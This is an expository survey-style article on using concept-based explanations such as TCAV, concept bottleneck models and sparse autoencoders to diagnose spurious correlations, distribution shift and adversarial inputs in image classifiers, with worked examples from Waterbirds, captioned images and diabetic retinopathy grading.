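# Concept-based explanations as diagnostic tools under distribution shift

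## Concepts inside a network and the ways its inputs can change

Concept-based explanations describe what a neural network responds to in terms people can recognise, such as "striped", "indoors" or "water background". Most represent each term as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its answer. Researchers have used these explanations as diagnostic tools since 2017, and much of that work concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives.

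The Waterbirds dataset is a compact example. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes showing either water (ocean or a lake) or land (forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists the exact counts as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

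Those counts make the background a very good predictor of the type of bird. A waterbird appears in 85% of the training photographs with a water background, but in fewer than 2% of those with a land background. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training set. If all the backgrounds were swapped, it would be wrong 95% of the time. A real network may use both bird and background, and its accuracy on photographs like the training ones does not show how much it relies on each, which is why it is useful to examine what happens inside the network.

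### Activations, directions and scores

An image classifier works in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers. The list that one layer computes for an input x is that input's activations, written φ(x). It is a vector with d entries, or equivalently a point in d-dimensional space.

A concept is a property that a person can name or recognise, and a concept vector is a direction in activation space that represents it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines "concept" more broadly, so that a network can have concepts for which people have no word. Diagnosis mostly needs the narrower sense, because somebody has to read the result. Individual neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated, so a direction, which can describe a pattern across many neurons, is usually a better candidate for representing a concept such as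 water than a single neuron.

The concept score measures how strongly a photograph's activations φ(x) point along a concept vector c. It is the dot product of φ(x) and c, with c scaled to length 1. In a toy layer with two neurons, activations of (3, 1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The score has no natural unit and means little except in comparison with the scores of other inputs. To score many concepts, an analyst stacks their scaled vectors, together called a concept bank, as the rows of a matrix C and computes Cφ(x). The bank is fixed if nobody changes it after the model goes into use.

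All of this assumes that a network represents concepts as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings and fails in others, because some networks are known to encode information nonlinearly. A low score for "water background" can therefore mean either that the photograph shows no water or that the vector does not capture how the network represents water.

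### Where concept vectors come from

In the oldest method, described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the sensitivity test TCAV, a person collects images that show the concept and a second set of random images. Both sets go through the network, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept vector is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the concept examples. The images need not come from the model's training data, and a small number can be enough. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) used 50 pairs per concept. The choice of images matters a good deal, though. If every example of "water background" also shows open sky, the vector will probably partly represent sky.

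Text can replace the images. A vision-language model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to map both into a shared space. Given the word "stripes", the text encoder outputs a vector that can be compared directly with an image's activations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their words from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts, by looking up what each class has, is part of or is made of. Using text takes far less work than collecting photographs, but it requires a network whose activations share a space with text, and the results are only as good as what the model has learned about the word. They warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts such as "blue whitish veil", a sign that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

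A third source of concepts is the activations themselves, without labels or a word list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features out of a large set. In slightly simplified notation from *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), an encoder E computes feature values z = σ(E(φ(x) − b₀)) from the activations φ(x), where σ sets most entries to zero, and a decoder D rebuilds the activations as Dz + b₀. Training reduces the rebuilding error while keeping z sparse. Each feature has its own direction, a column of D, and these directions form the dictionary. The dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons because a layer may carry more features than it has dimensions (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). SAE designs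 differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early ones penalise the sum of the feature values; TopK versions keep only the K largest values for each input; BatchTopK versions apply the limit across a whole batch, so a cluttered photograph can use more features than a plain one.

SAE features are unlabeled, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate each feature and decide what, if anything, they have in common. Klotz and colleagues stress that features may not match human concepts, since one concept may split over several features and concepts that usually occur together may merge into one. On Waterbirds, a single feature for "duck on a lake" would be unsurprising but unhelpful. SAEs are also unstable, in that small changes in dictionary size or training settings can produce quite different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well. This instability is central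 to the argument of *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025).

Rocchi and colleagues also observe that supervised and unsupervised methods both produce a set of directions in activation space but differ in how they choose it. Any of the three sources can therefore fill the matrix C. For diagnosis, the practical difference is when the concepts are named. With example images or words, a person names the concepts beforehand and can find only those. An SAE may find a property that nobody had listed, but someone then has to interpret it.

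### Classifiers that predict from concepts

The concept scores described so far are measured separately from the model's prediction, but a model can also be built to predict from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained classifiers of the form f(g(x)), where g predicts a set of concepts from the input and f predicts the label using only those concepts. For birds, the concepts were attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Images need concept labels only during training. If a person sees that the model has got a concept wrong, they can correct its value and see how the prediction changes.

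Later versions avoid most of the labelling by placing a concept bank on top of a large pretrained network. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, write such a concept bottleneck model (CBM) as

class outputs = W C φ(x) + b

Here φ(x) denotes the activations, C the m concept vectors, W a table of weights with one row per class and one column per concept, and b a constant for each class. The model predicts the class with the highest output.

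An invented model has two concepts, "webbed feet" and "water background", whose weights for the class "waterbird" are 1 and 2. A duck on a lake scores 2 and 3 on these concepts, so its waterbird output is 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8 (with b at zero). If pasting the duck into a forest lowers the water score to −3 and leaves the webbed-feet score unchanged, the output falls to 2 − 6 = −4. Anyone who reads the scores and weights can see what went wrong, and setting the second weight to zero would give the duck an output of 2 in both places.

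Because W and C multiply to give a single matrix, a CBM of this kind is an ordinary linear classifier on the activations, except that any part of φ(x) orthogonal to every concept vector has no effect on the output. The design is attractive because the concept scores therefore account for the whole prediction. However, the classifier cannot use information that the concept bank does not cover, even if the underlying network represents it well.

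### What can change in the data

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and labels y. Source data come from before a change (usually they are the training data) and target data from after it. Distribution shift means that the two joint distributions differ. Since P(x, y) equals P(x) times P(y given x), and also P(y) times P(x given y), one can ask which factor moved. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the usual names:

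- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y given x) does not. The photographs look different, but the same photograph would still get the same label.
- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x given y) does not. Waterbirds become more common during migration, say, while each kind of bird looks as it did before.
- In concept shift, P(y given x) changes. The same photograph now has a different correct label.

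Real shifts are rarely of only one type. Label shift also changes P(x), because when waterbirds become more common, so do pictures of them. Papers also categorize shifts differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) groups changes in P(y given x) with the appearance of classes absent from the training set, as when a classifier for cats and dogs is given a picture of a fox.

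Swapping the backgrounds is a covariate shift, since a duck in a forest is still a duck. The probability of "waterbird" given the whole photograph stays the same, but the probability given only a water background falls from 85% to under 2% when every training background is swapped. The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, which means it holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Such a correlation exists in the source data before any shift, and the shift breaks it and exposes a model that depended on it. *AIM* (2025) uses both the 95% version of Waterbirds and a harsher one, in which every training waterbird is over water and every landbird is over land. In the harsher version, a rule based on the background fits the training labels as well as a rule based on the bird.

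Adversarial perturbations are also covariate shift, at least formally, because the input changes while the correct label stays the same. An attacker adds a change δ to the photograph, small enough that a person still sees the same bird, to make the model answer wrongly. Unlike a change of scenery, δ is chosen to exploit a particular model. It can be tiny by any measure of pixel difference and still have a large effect on the output.

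Data drift is distribution shift that arises over time in the inputs of a deployed model, whatever the cause. The relation between inputs and labels may also change. Tamang and colleagues give the example of models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, and fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads.

The term "concept drift" can cause confusion because, in the study of data streams, "concept" means the relation that the model is supposed to learn, not a human concept such as "striped". Yang and colleagues give "concept drift" as another name for concept shift, a change in P(y given x), and some authors use it more loosely for any change in the data distribution over time. If the people who label the photographs decided to count kingfishers as waterbirds, that would be concept drift, even though the concept scores would stay the same. By contrast,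 Choi and colleagues use the similar term "concept-level shift" for changes that alter the distribution of concept scores, such as replacing water with land. They use "low-level shift" for noise or blur that ought to leave the scores unchanged.

### Three questions for a diagnosis

Suppose the bird classifier receives new photographs without labels. Its owners may want to know whether the input distribution, P(x), has changed. They do not need concepts to find out. A statistical test that compares old activations with new ones can detect a change with high confidence without showing what changed.

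Identifying which concepts changed is harder. Some shifts are missed by the natural approach, which is to compare each concept's scores before and after and report, for instance, that "water background" has become rarer while "webbed feet" has not. Imagine a dataset with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and the usual 95% split, so that half of the photographs show water. After a complete swap of backgrounds, half still show water and the share of birds with webbed feet is also the same. The swap changes which birds appear with which background, and only a joint comparison of the concept scores would show this.

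Whether the model relies on a concept it should not use is a property of the model and can be determined before any shift occurs. A high score for "water background" is evidence that the photograph contains water, but it does not show that the water affected the prediction. In a CBM, the weights in W provide that information. An ordinary network needs a separate measure of sensitivity, such as the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the concept vector raises the output for that class. If two bird classifiers receive the same swapped photographs, an alarm that monitors only the photographs will go off for both, even if only one classifier uses the background.

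## TCAV and its first uses as a diagnostic test, 2017–2018

Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) in November 2017, when saliency maps were among the most popular tools for examining image classifiers. A saliency map is a heat map that weights each pixel of an image based on the derivative of the class output with respect to that pixel. A bright patch along the shoreline in a picture of a duck means small changes to those pixels would have a comparatively large effect on the "waterbird" output.

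Kim and colleagues objected that a saliency map covers only one photograph. To learn about a whole class, a person has to look through many maps and form an overall impression. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, it is hard to say how much ears matter to the class "cat". People also cannot choose which concepts a map tests. Kim and colleagues' 2018 slides on the work include a photograph that a network classified as a cash machine. A viewer might want to know whether the person or the glasses in the picture mattered, but the map scores only individual pixels.

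Some researchers also doubted whether saliency maps reflected the model at all. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks, and another in which a meaningless preprocessing step changed the maps substantially. Their method, TCAV, works on a trained network without retraining it, lets the analyst choose the concept, and gives one number for a whole class.

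### From example images to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's output for "zebra". The analyst picks a layer and obtains a concept vector c of length 1 for "striped" by training a linear classifier on the activations of striped and random photographs. (In a convolutional network these activations form a stack of grids, which the analyst first has to flatten into one long vector.)

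Next come photographs of zebras. For each one, the analyst computes what would happen to the zebra output if the activations moved slightly along c. Let h be the function that turns the layer's activations φ(x) into the zebra output, meaning the raw output before the network converts it into a probability. The sensitivity of that output to stripes is a directional derivative:

S(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [h(φ(x) + εc) − h(φ(x))] / ε = ∇h(φ(x)) · c

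The gradient ∇h(φ(x)) measures how fast the output changes with each neuron's activation. Its dot product with c is positive if a small step towards stripes raises the zebra output for this photograph, and negative if the step lowers it. The step changes the activations, not the photograph, and there may be no real picture that would produce the resulting activations.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is above zero. With a layer of two neurons and c = (0.6, 0.8), five photographs might give these values:

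| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity S(x) | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | yes |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.8 | yes |
| C | (1, −1) | −0.2 | no |
| D | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | yes |
| E | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | no |

Three of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5. A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the output for almost every photograph in the class, and a score near 0 means that it raises the output for almost none. A score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent direction of influence.

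The TCAV score ignores the size of each sensitivity. Photographs C and E count the same, although the effect in E is three times as large. A score of 0.9 for stripes therefore means that stripes have a positive effect on the zebra output in 90% of the photographs, but not that the effect is strong. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead.

Counting signs works worst when sensitivities are close to zero, because a slightly different concept vector can turn a yes into a no. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how steeply the function rises. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about one half, and a very large α brings back the original score. If α is 1 divided by the standard error of the sensitivity, the result estimates the probability that the true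 sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for either sign. With a standard error of 0.2, photograph D would count as 0.84 rather than 1.

### The significance test

Any two sets of images yield a concept vector, even if both sets are random. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, using the same concept images but a new batch of random images each time. Each run gives one TCAV score for the same concept, class and layer, and they use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which here halves the threshold for significance, and report only results that passed.

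The choice of 0.5 makes sense because it is the average score over many pairs in which a second random set replaces the concept set. Swapping the two random sets reverses the vector, which flips the sign of every sensitivity and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2.

At one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" received a high score for the class "zebra", but the test rejected this odd result. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

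However, the test is fairly easy to pass. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, their mean has a standard error of about 0.013, so a mean of 0.54 is significant even though it indicates almost no consistent influence. The test also does not check the quality of the concept images, which are the same in every run, so open sky in every picture of water would affect all 500 vectors. Even if a batch of random photographs replaced the concept images, its accidental peculiarities might produce scores consistently above or below 0.5 when the vectors are retrained against new random images. In their slides, Kim and colleagues describe the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors, which guards better against such accidents, provided the random vectors come from many different batches.

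*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images per run. The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows, because some photographs have sensitivities so close to zero that their signs keep changing. Averaging over s separate runs reduces this variance in proportion to 1/s, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs of modest size for a stable score. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the images for a single vector and compute their smooth score, which under their model can match the mean of the repeated runs with no larger variance. Neither approach addresses the concept vector's dependence on the choice of concept images, which becomes a bigger problem once the data change.

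### Relative concept vectors

Related concepts tend to have similar vectors. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair, whose vectors are far from orthogonal, so a step towards one is partly a step towards the other. High TCAV scores for both would not show which of the two the network distinguishes.

A relative concept vector comes from a classifier trained to separate examples of one concept from examples of another, using no random images. To compare several textures, the analyst trains a classifier for each one against the others combined, for example striped images against dotted and meshed ones.

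In the two-neuron layer, suppose "striped" has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and "dotted" has (0.8, 0.6). A photograph with gradient (1, 0) has a sensitivity of 0.6 to stripes and 0.8 to dots. The direction from dots to stripes is roughly the difference between the vectors, (−0.2, 0.2), and its inner product with the gradient is −0.2. Replacing dots with stripes would therefore lower the output, which neither sensitivity shows on its own.

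Kim and colleagues used relative vectors in many of their experiments. A high relative score for stripes means that stripes favour "zebra" more than dots or mesh do. The score may therefore change if the alternatives change, even when the network and the zebra images stay the same.

### Presence and sensitivity

The concept score φ(x) · c measures the presence of stripes, while the sensitivity ∇h(φ(x)) · c measures how the output would change with more stripes.

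An image's concept score can be low when the model's output is sensitive to the concept, and high when it isn't. A plain brown horse should have a low concept score for stripes, but a step towards stripes may raise the model's zebra output considerably. A boldly striped zebra should have a high score, but adding more stripes may do nothing if the zebra output has already levelled off.

The difference is clearest near the end of a network. If only a linear map follows the chosen layer, the class output is h(φ(x)) = w · φ(x) + b, where w is a fixed list of weights. The gradient is then w for every input, so the sensitivity is always w · c. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states as a theorem that the TCAV score for a given vector is therefore 1 if w · c is positive and 0 otherwise, whatever the inputs. The paper notes that this usually applies at the average-pooling layer of common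 image classifiers such as ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, and uses the result to replace the calculation over images with a single dot product.

If w = (1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8), then w · c = 0.6. Two photographs with activations (3, 1) and (2, 2) have concept scores of 2.6 and 2.8. After the data drift, two new photographs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and concept scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The mean concept score drops from 2.7 to 0.7, but the TCAV score is 1 both before and after. An owner who recomputed the TCAV score every week would always get 1, whatever photographs the cameras sent.

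One of Aslam and colleagues' own results shows how easy it is to misread a score from such a layer. They trained an Inception network to tell blond from non-blond hair in celebrity photographs, and tested the concept "necktie" for the non-blond class. At the last block before average pooling, 30 concept vectors gave a mean TCAV score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, which is what 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would give. For any one vector, every photograph responded in the same direction, but that direction varied from vector to vector. The mean alone could be misread as showing that about half of the photographs responded positively to neckties.

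At earlier layers, the rest of the network is nonlinear, so the gradient differs between inputs and the TCAV score can change when the inputs drift. The score is still an awkward measure of drift because it may change when the new photographs fall where the output has a different slope, even if as many of them show stripes as before. TCAV also needs a set of images from one class. If a deployed model's inputs are unlabeled, the analyst would have to use the predicted class, and the score can then change simply because the network has started to assign different photographs to that class.

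For the bird classifier, a TCAV score of 1 for "water background" at the last layer would be a useful warning before any swap of backgrounds. The score would still be 1 after the swap, so an owner would have to monitor the concept scores instead to notice the change.

Schnoor and colleagues use the linear classifier's accuracy to judge whether a network's activations contain information about a concept, and sensitivity to judge whether the network uses the concept in its prediction. Kim and colleagues measured that accuracy at each layer on held-out images. Classifiers for simple concepts such as colours were accurate throughout the network, and those for objects and people improved in the higher layers. A network may thus carry information about colour to its last layers but give it little weight when predicting a particular class.

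### Captions as a known shortcut

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they could find out independently what the predictions depended on. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each. In one version of the training set, the word always matched the picture. In the other versions, they replaced words at random, for instance with "rabbit". The noise level was the chance that a given picture's word was replaced. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level between 0 and 100%.

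At zero noise, a network could predict every training label from the caption alone. Kim and colleagues tested how much each network relied on captions by measuring its accuracy on test images with the captions removed. They then computed TCAV scores for an "image" concept, using pictures of the class, and a "caption" concept, using captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

For cabs, both the accuracy test and the TCAV scores indicated that all four networks used the image more than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept both rose as the training captions became noisier.

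For the cab class, the network trained on images with perfectly matching captions still relied mainly on the picture, although relying on the caption would not have caused errors in training.

Removing the captions is also a distribution shift, so this experiment is an early test of whether TCAV scores agree with a network's accuracy after a shift. The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence consists of four networks and two plotted classes. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the accuracy test is only an approximate standard. It shows whether a network can classify correctly from the picture alone. A network that could use either the picture or the caption would stay accurate without captions, but might still misclassify a picture of a cab captioned "cucumber". Testing with wrong captions would have distinguished such a network from one that ignored captions.

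Researchers later built larger tests of the same kind. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) uses pictures that combine an object with a scene, and compares the TCAV score for "dog" between a network that classifies the objects and one that classifies the scenes. The dog vector comes from 100 scenes with a dog and 100 without any object. A dog should matter much more for classifying objects than for classifying scenes, so the researchers know in advance that the object classifier should have the higher score.

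### Fifty people and their saliency maps

Kim and colleagues used the caption networks to find out what people learn from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each worker maps from one network, trained with either 0% or 100% caption noise. Each worker did six tasks, one for every combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model, each on a ten-point scale, and then rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

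The workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings either did not differ significantly between picture and caption or favored the wrong one. They were highly confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. Whenever one kind of map led workers to the right concept, the other kind did not, so switching from one kind to the other would not have solved the problem.

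The experiment is good evidence that people cannot reliably tell from a few heat maps which of two features a classifier depends on. It is weaker evidence that TCAV works better, because no group in it saw TCAV scores. A bar chart showing a higher score for "image" than for "caption" would presumably be easier to read, but its readers could also make mistakes, such as taking a score of 0.9 to mean a strong effect. The workers were not specialists, and engineers who regularly use saliency maps might do better.

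### GoogLeNet and Inception V3

With some reason to trust the scores, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were among the networks' class labels. The example images came from existing labelled collections and an image search engine.

Many results were as one would hope. Red mattered to "fire engine", stripes to "zebra" and Siberian huskies to "dogsled". Texture's influence on "zebra" was already visible in earlier layers.

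Other results suggested associations in the training photographs. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". Earlier researchers had noticed that the class "ping-pong ball" was correlated with people of a particular race, and TCAV measured this correlation, which was stronger in layers closer to the final one. For "dumbbell", the concept "arms" scored higher than the other concepts tested, with only 30 pictures per concept. Researchers at Google had seen signs of this association in 2015, when a picture generated to show what a network associated with dumbbells included an arm holding one.

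The dumbbell case suggests that a network might miss a dumbbell when no arm is in the picture, such as one lying on the floor. Kim and colleagues did not test this. They showed that a step along the "arms" vector tends to raise the "dumbbell" output. This is a reason to collect photographs of dumbbells without arms, and the network's accuracy on them would show whether it fails this way.

The apron result needs more careful interpretation, because a vector for "female" may include whatever else is typical of the example pictures, such as clothing. To check what a vector captures, Kim and colleagues sort unrelated images by how closely their activations align with it, then look at the top and bottom of the list. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, like those on suits and ties. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector,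 the top three showed women wearing neckties. Such lists can confirm that a vector captures roughly the intended concept, and can also reveal that it includes associated features, such as a CEO's suit.

### Diabetic retinopathy

The most practical test used a classifier that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe, or "proliferative", form) and depend on visible signs. On the international scale, grade 1 means only microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and small haemorrhages raise the grade to 2 (Cleland, 2023, *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*). The task suits TCAV well because doctors already have names for these signs.

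For grade 4, on which the model was accurate, the TCAV scores matched medical practice. Three groups of signs that doctors associate with that grade scored high: scars from laser treatment, bleeding in front of the retina or into the eye's interior, and new blood vessels with fibrous tissue. (*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) spells out the abbreviations in the original chart.) Venous beading, an irregular swelling of the veins that Cleland's table lists as a sign of grade 3, scored low.

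The results for grade 1 were more mixed. Microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did a concept labelled HMA, an abbreviation that eye specialists commonly use for haemorrhages and microaneurysms together. Kim and colleagues found HMA more often in grade 2 images than in grade 1 images. The model also often predicted grade 2 for patients with grade 1. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on HMA for grade 1. Kim and colleagues present this as an example of how TCAV could help an expert understand and correct a model's errors.

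The match between the score and the error is suggestive, but it does not explain the error. A high TCAV score for HMA in grade 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the grade 1 output. Taken alone, that would make the model more likely to choose grade 1, but the error was to choose grade 2. An explanation would have to show that HMA raises the grade 2 output by even more, which TCAV scores cannot do because they ignore magnitude. No one reduced the model's dependence on HMA to see whether the errors went away.

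*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), which Kim and colleagues cite for the model, also contains a competing explanation. Krause and colleagues convert the network's confidence values into a grade with a series of thresholds, starting with the most severe grade and working down. They set the thresholds to catch as much disease as possible, which is sensible for screening but pushes grades upwards. In 53 of the 56 cases where the model differed from specialists by two grades or more, its grade was too high, and Krause and colleagues attribute the imbalance to this setting. The thresholds could also produce many of the errors at grade 1, whatever the network has learned about haemorrhages. TCAV would not detect this effect, because the thresholds are applied after the output that TCAV examines.

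Krause and colleagues report that specialists often disagreed over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, and that this distinction decides between grades 1 and 2 when there are no other findings. If the network's activations for the two signs are similar, their concept vectors will overlap, and HMA will score high for grade 1 partly because microaneurysms do. Relative vectors reduce this overlap but can hardly remove it when one concept contains the other.

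*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Storås and Sundgaard, 2024) found a similar pattern with a different network and different data. It tested six signs on a DenseNet model that graded 81.2% of its test images correctly. Microaneurysms ranked highest for grade 1, in line with the guidelines. For grade 2, the top sign was a kind of abnormal small vessel that doctors mainly associate with grade 3, so a sign of the next grade up again scored high, this time one grade further along the scale. Such networks may blur neighbouring grades, or the concept vectors may, and TCAV scores alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

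### What the analyst has to supply

Kim and colleagues stress that analysts don't have to choose the concepts before training. Even years later, an analyst can collect pictures of a new concept and test it on the trained network with the same procedure. In the test of dumbbells and arms, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

Examples of specialised concepts are harder to find. Storås and Sundgaard used four collections of images in which experts had marked the signs of retinopathy. For each sign, they took 45 images that showed it and 45 that did not, balanced so that other signs appeared about equally in both sets. Only one collection marked the growth of new blood vessels, one of the most important signs of severe disease, and it contained 49 images that showed it. Their vector for that sign therefore used almost every example they had, all from the same source.

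The analyst also has to think of the concept to test. In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues had written the captions themselves and knew to test for them. Someone who received only the trained network and a few clean photographs of cucumbers might have tested "green", "striped" and "bumpy", but would have had no reason to test for a word at the bottom of the picture.

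## Concept scores as a warning of adversarial inputs

Watching for adversarial images may take less guesswork than looking for a shortcut, because the analyst only has to know which concept measurements are usual for each class and notice when an image departs from them. Kim and colleagues tried this idea on the zebra class in an appendix to their TCAV paper.

They attacked the network with one step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). To push an image x towards the class "zebra", the method computes

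x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x))

where J is the network's loss for the answer "zebra" (the lower the loss, the more confident the answer) and ε is a small number. Each pixel value goes up or down by ε, whichever lowers the loss.

Kim and colleagues altered random noise and randomly chosen photographs of things other than zebras so that the network classified them as zebras, at 100% for the noise and 99% for the photographs. The changes to the photographs were too small to see. Real zebras had a high TCAV score for "striped", but the distribution of TCAV scores in both adversarial sets was different from that for real zebras.

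Kim and colleagues suggested that this difference could trigger an alert. The owner of a model would record the usual distribution of TCAV scores for each class over a collection of concepts, and compare suspicious images with it. This seems to be the first proposal to monitor a model's inputs through concepts, though they wrote that it might not be enough to build a defence on.

A TCAV score is harder to use as an alert in practice because it is computed over a set of images. An attacker may send only one, and the score for a single image can only be 0 or 1. An alert would also never go off at the last layer, because the sensitivity there is the same for every input.

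### What an attack changes inside a network

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, examined how attacks change the activations themselves. They took five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 50 images from each of eight classes, such as taxi, zebra and banana. They used three methods to push every image towards each of the other seven classes, which gave 42,000 adversarial images. Two methods, BIM and PGD, repeat small steps like the one in FGSM. The third, C&W (after Carlini and Wagner), searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer. A separate set of images carried a visible adversarial patch.

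Every attack changed the activations more in deeper layers. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, BIM and PGD reduced the cosine similarity between original and attacked activations to nearly 0.2, where 1 means they point in the same direction. C&W usually changed the activations less.

To see which concepts had changed, Mikriukov and colleagues split the activations into a few recurring directions and looked at the image regions where each was strong. When they attacked images of fire trucks to make ResNet18 classify them as taxis, a concept for the bottom of the cabin dropped from first to third in importance, and the "windshield" concept highlighted different areas. BIM also produced a new concept that they could not interpret. C&W caused the fewest such changes in all five networks. In rare cases, an attack changed only the concepts' weights and order, so an alarm triggered by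 new or missing concepts would not go off.

They then split the perturbation inside the network, φ(x + δ) − φ(x), into three directions and moved the original activations along one at a time. One or two of the three were usually enough to raise the confidence in the target class and lower it in the original class, though more slowly than the full perturbation did. Attacks with the same target class had similar directions, regardless of the starting class and largely regardless of the attack method. For example, the directions were similar for attacks that turned bananas, horses and fire trucks into taxis.

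An owner might therefore watch for inputs that lie far along the direction typical of attacks on "taxi". However, images of real taxis probably lie far along it too, since moving in that direction raises the taxi output, so a detector would have to tell them apart from attacks. Mikriukov and colleagues left detection to future work.

*Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing*, a preliminary study by Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues, found a similar effect of depth with named concepts. They trained a linear classifier for each concept at each layer of a CLIP image encoder, then attacked a picture of a lemon until the model called it a tomato. At the last layer, the probability of "ovaloid" fell and that of "sphere" rose. At the first and middle layers they checked, the probability of "sphere" did not change. When they attacked a lemon towards "banana", which is also yellow, the probability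 of "yellow" stayed the same at all three layers.

They propose flagging an image when the network's early and late layers give different scores for a concept. However, their "sphere" classifier works better at later layers even on clean images, so an ordinary image of a tomato might also be flagged. They expect the method to suit only simple concepts that early layers already represent, and they are not yet sure that their classifiers measure the intended concepts.

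### Sensitivities of a single image

Li, Tan and colleagues turned Kim and colleagues' idea into a working detector in *Interpretable Adversarial Example Detection via High-Level Concept Activation Vector*, published online in November 2024. For a single image, they compute how sensitive the predicted class's output is to each concept. They use these sensitivities directly instead of counting how many are positive, so they don't need a set of images.

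Li and colleagues extracted concepts without having to name them. They cut clean photographs of a class into patches, grouped patches with similar activations, and trained a concept vector for each group. About 60 photographs per class were enough. A linear classifier for each class then learned to separate clean from adversarial images using their sensitivities to these concepts.

The detector was tested on 100 ImageNet classes, each with 800 clean and 800 adversarial images, using eight attack methods that included FGSM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool. Its average accuracy was 97.9% on GoogLeNet, 95.6% on Inception V3 and 98.0% on ResNet34, compared with 92.6%, 89.1% and 91.6% for the best of four earlier detectors. It caught 95.8%, 91.1% and 96.1% of the adversarial images. Because half the images were clean, these figures imply that it raised almost no false alarms and that nearly all its errors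 were missed attacks.

On GoogLeNet, the detector's accuracy was 100% for Siberian huskies and 89.4% for stingrays. The attacks had replaced all five of the most important concepts for huskies but only one of the five for stingrays, which fits the idea that the detector relies on changes in the concepts.

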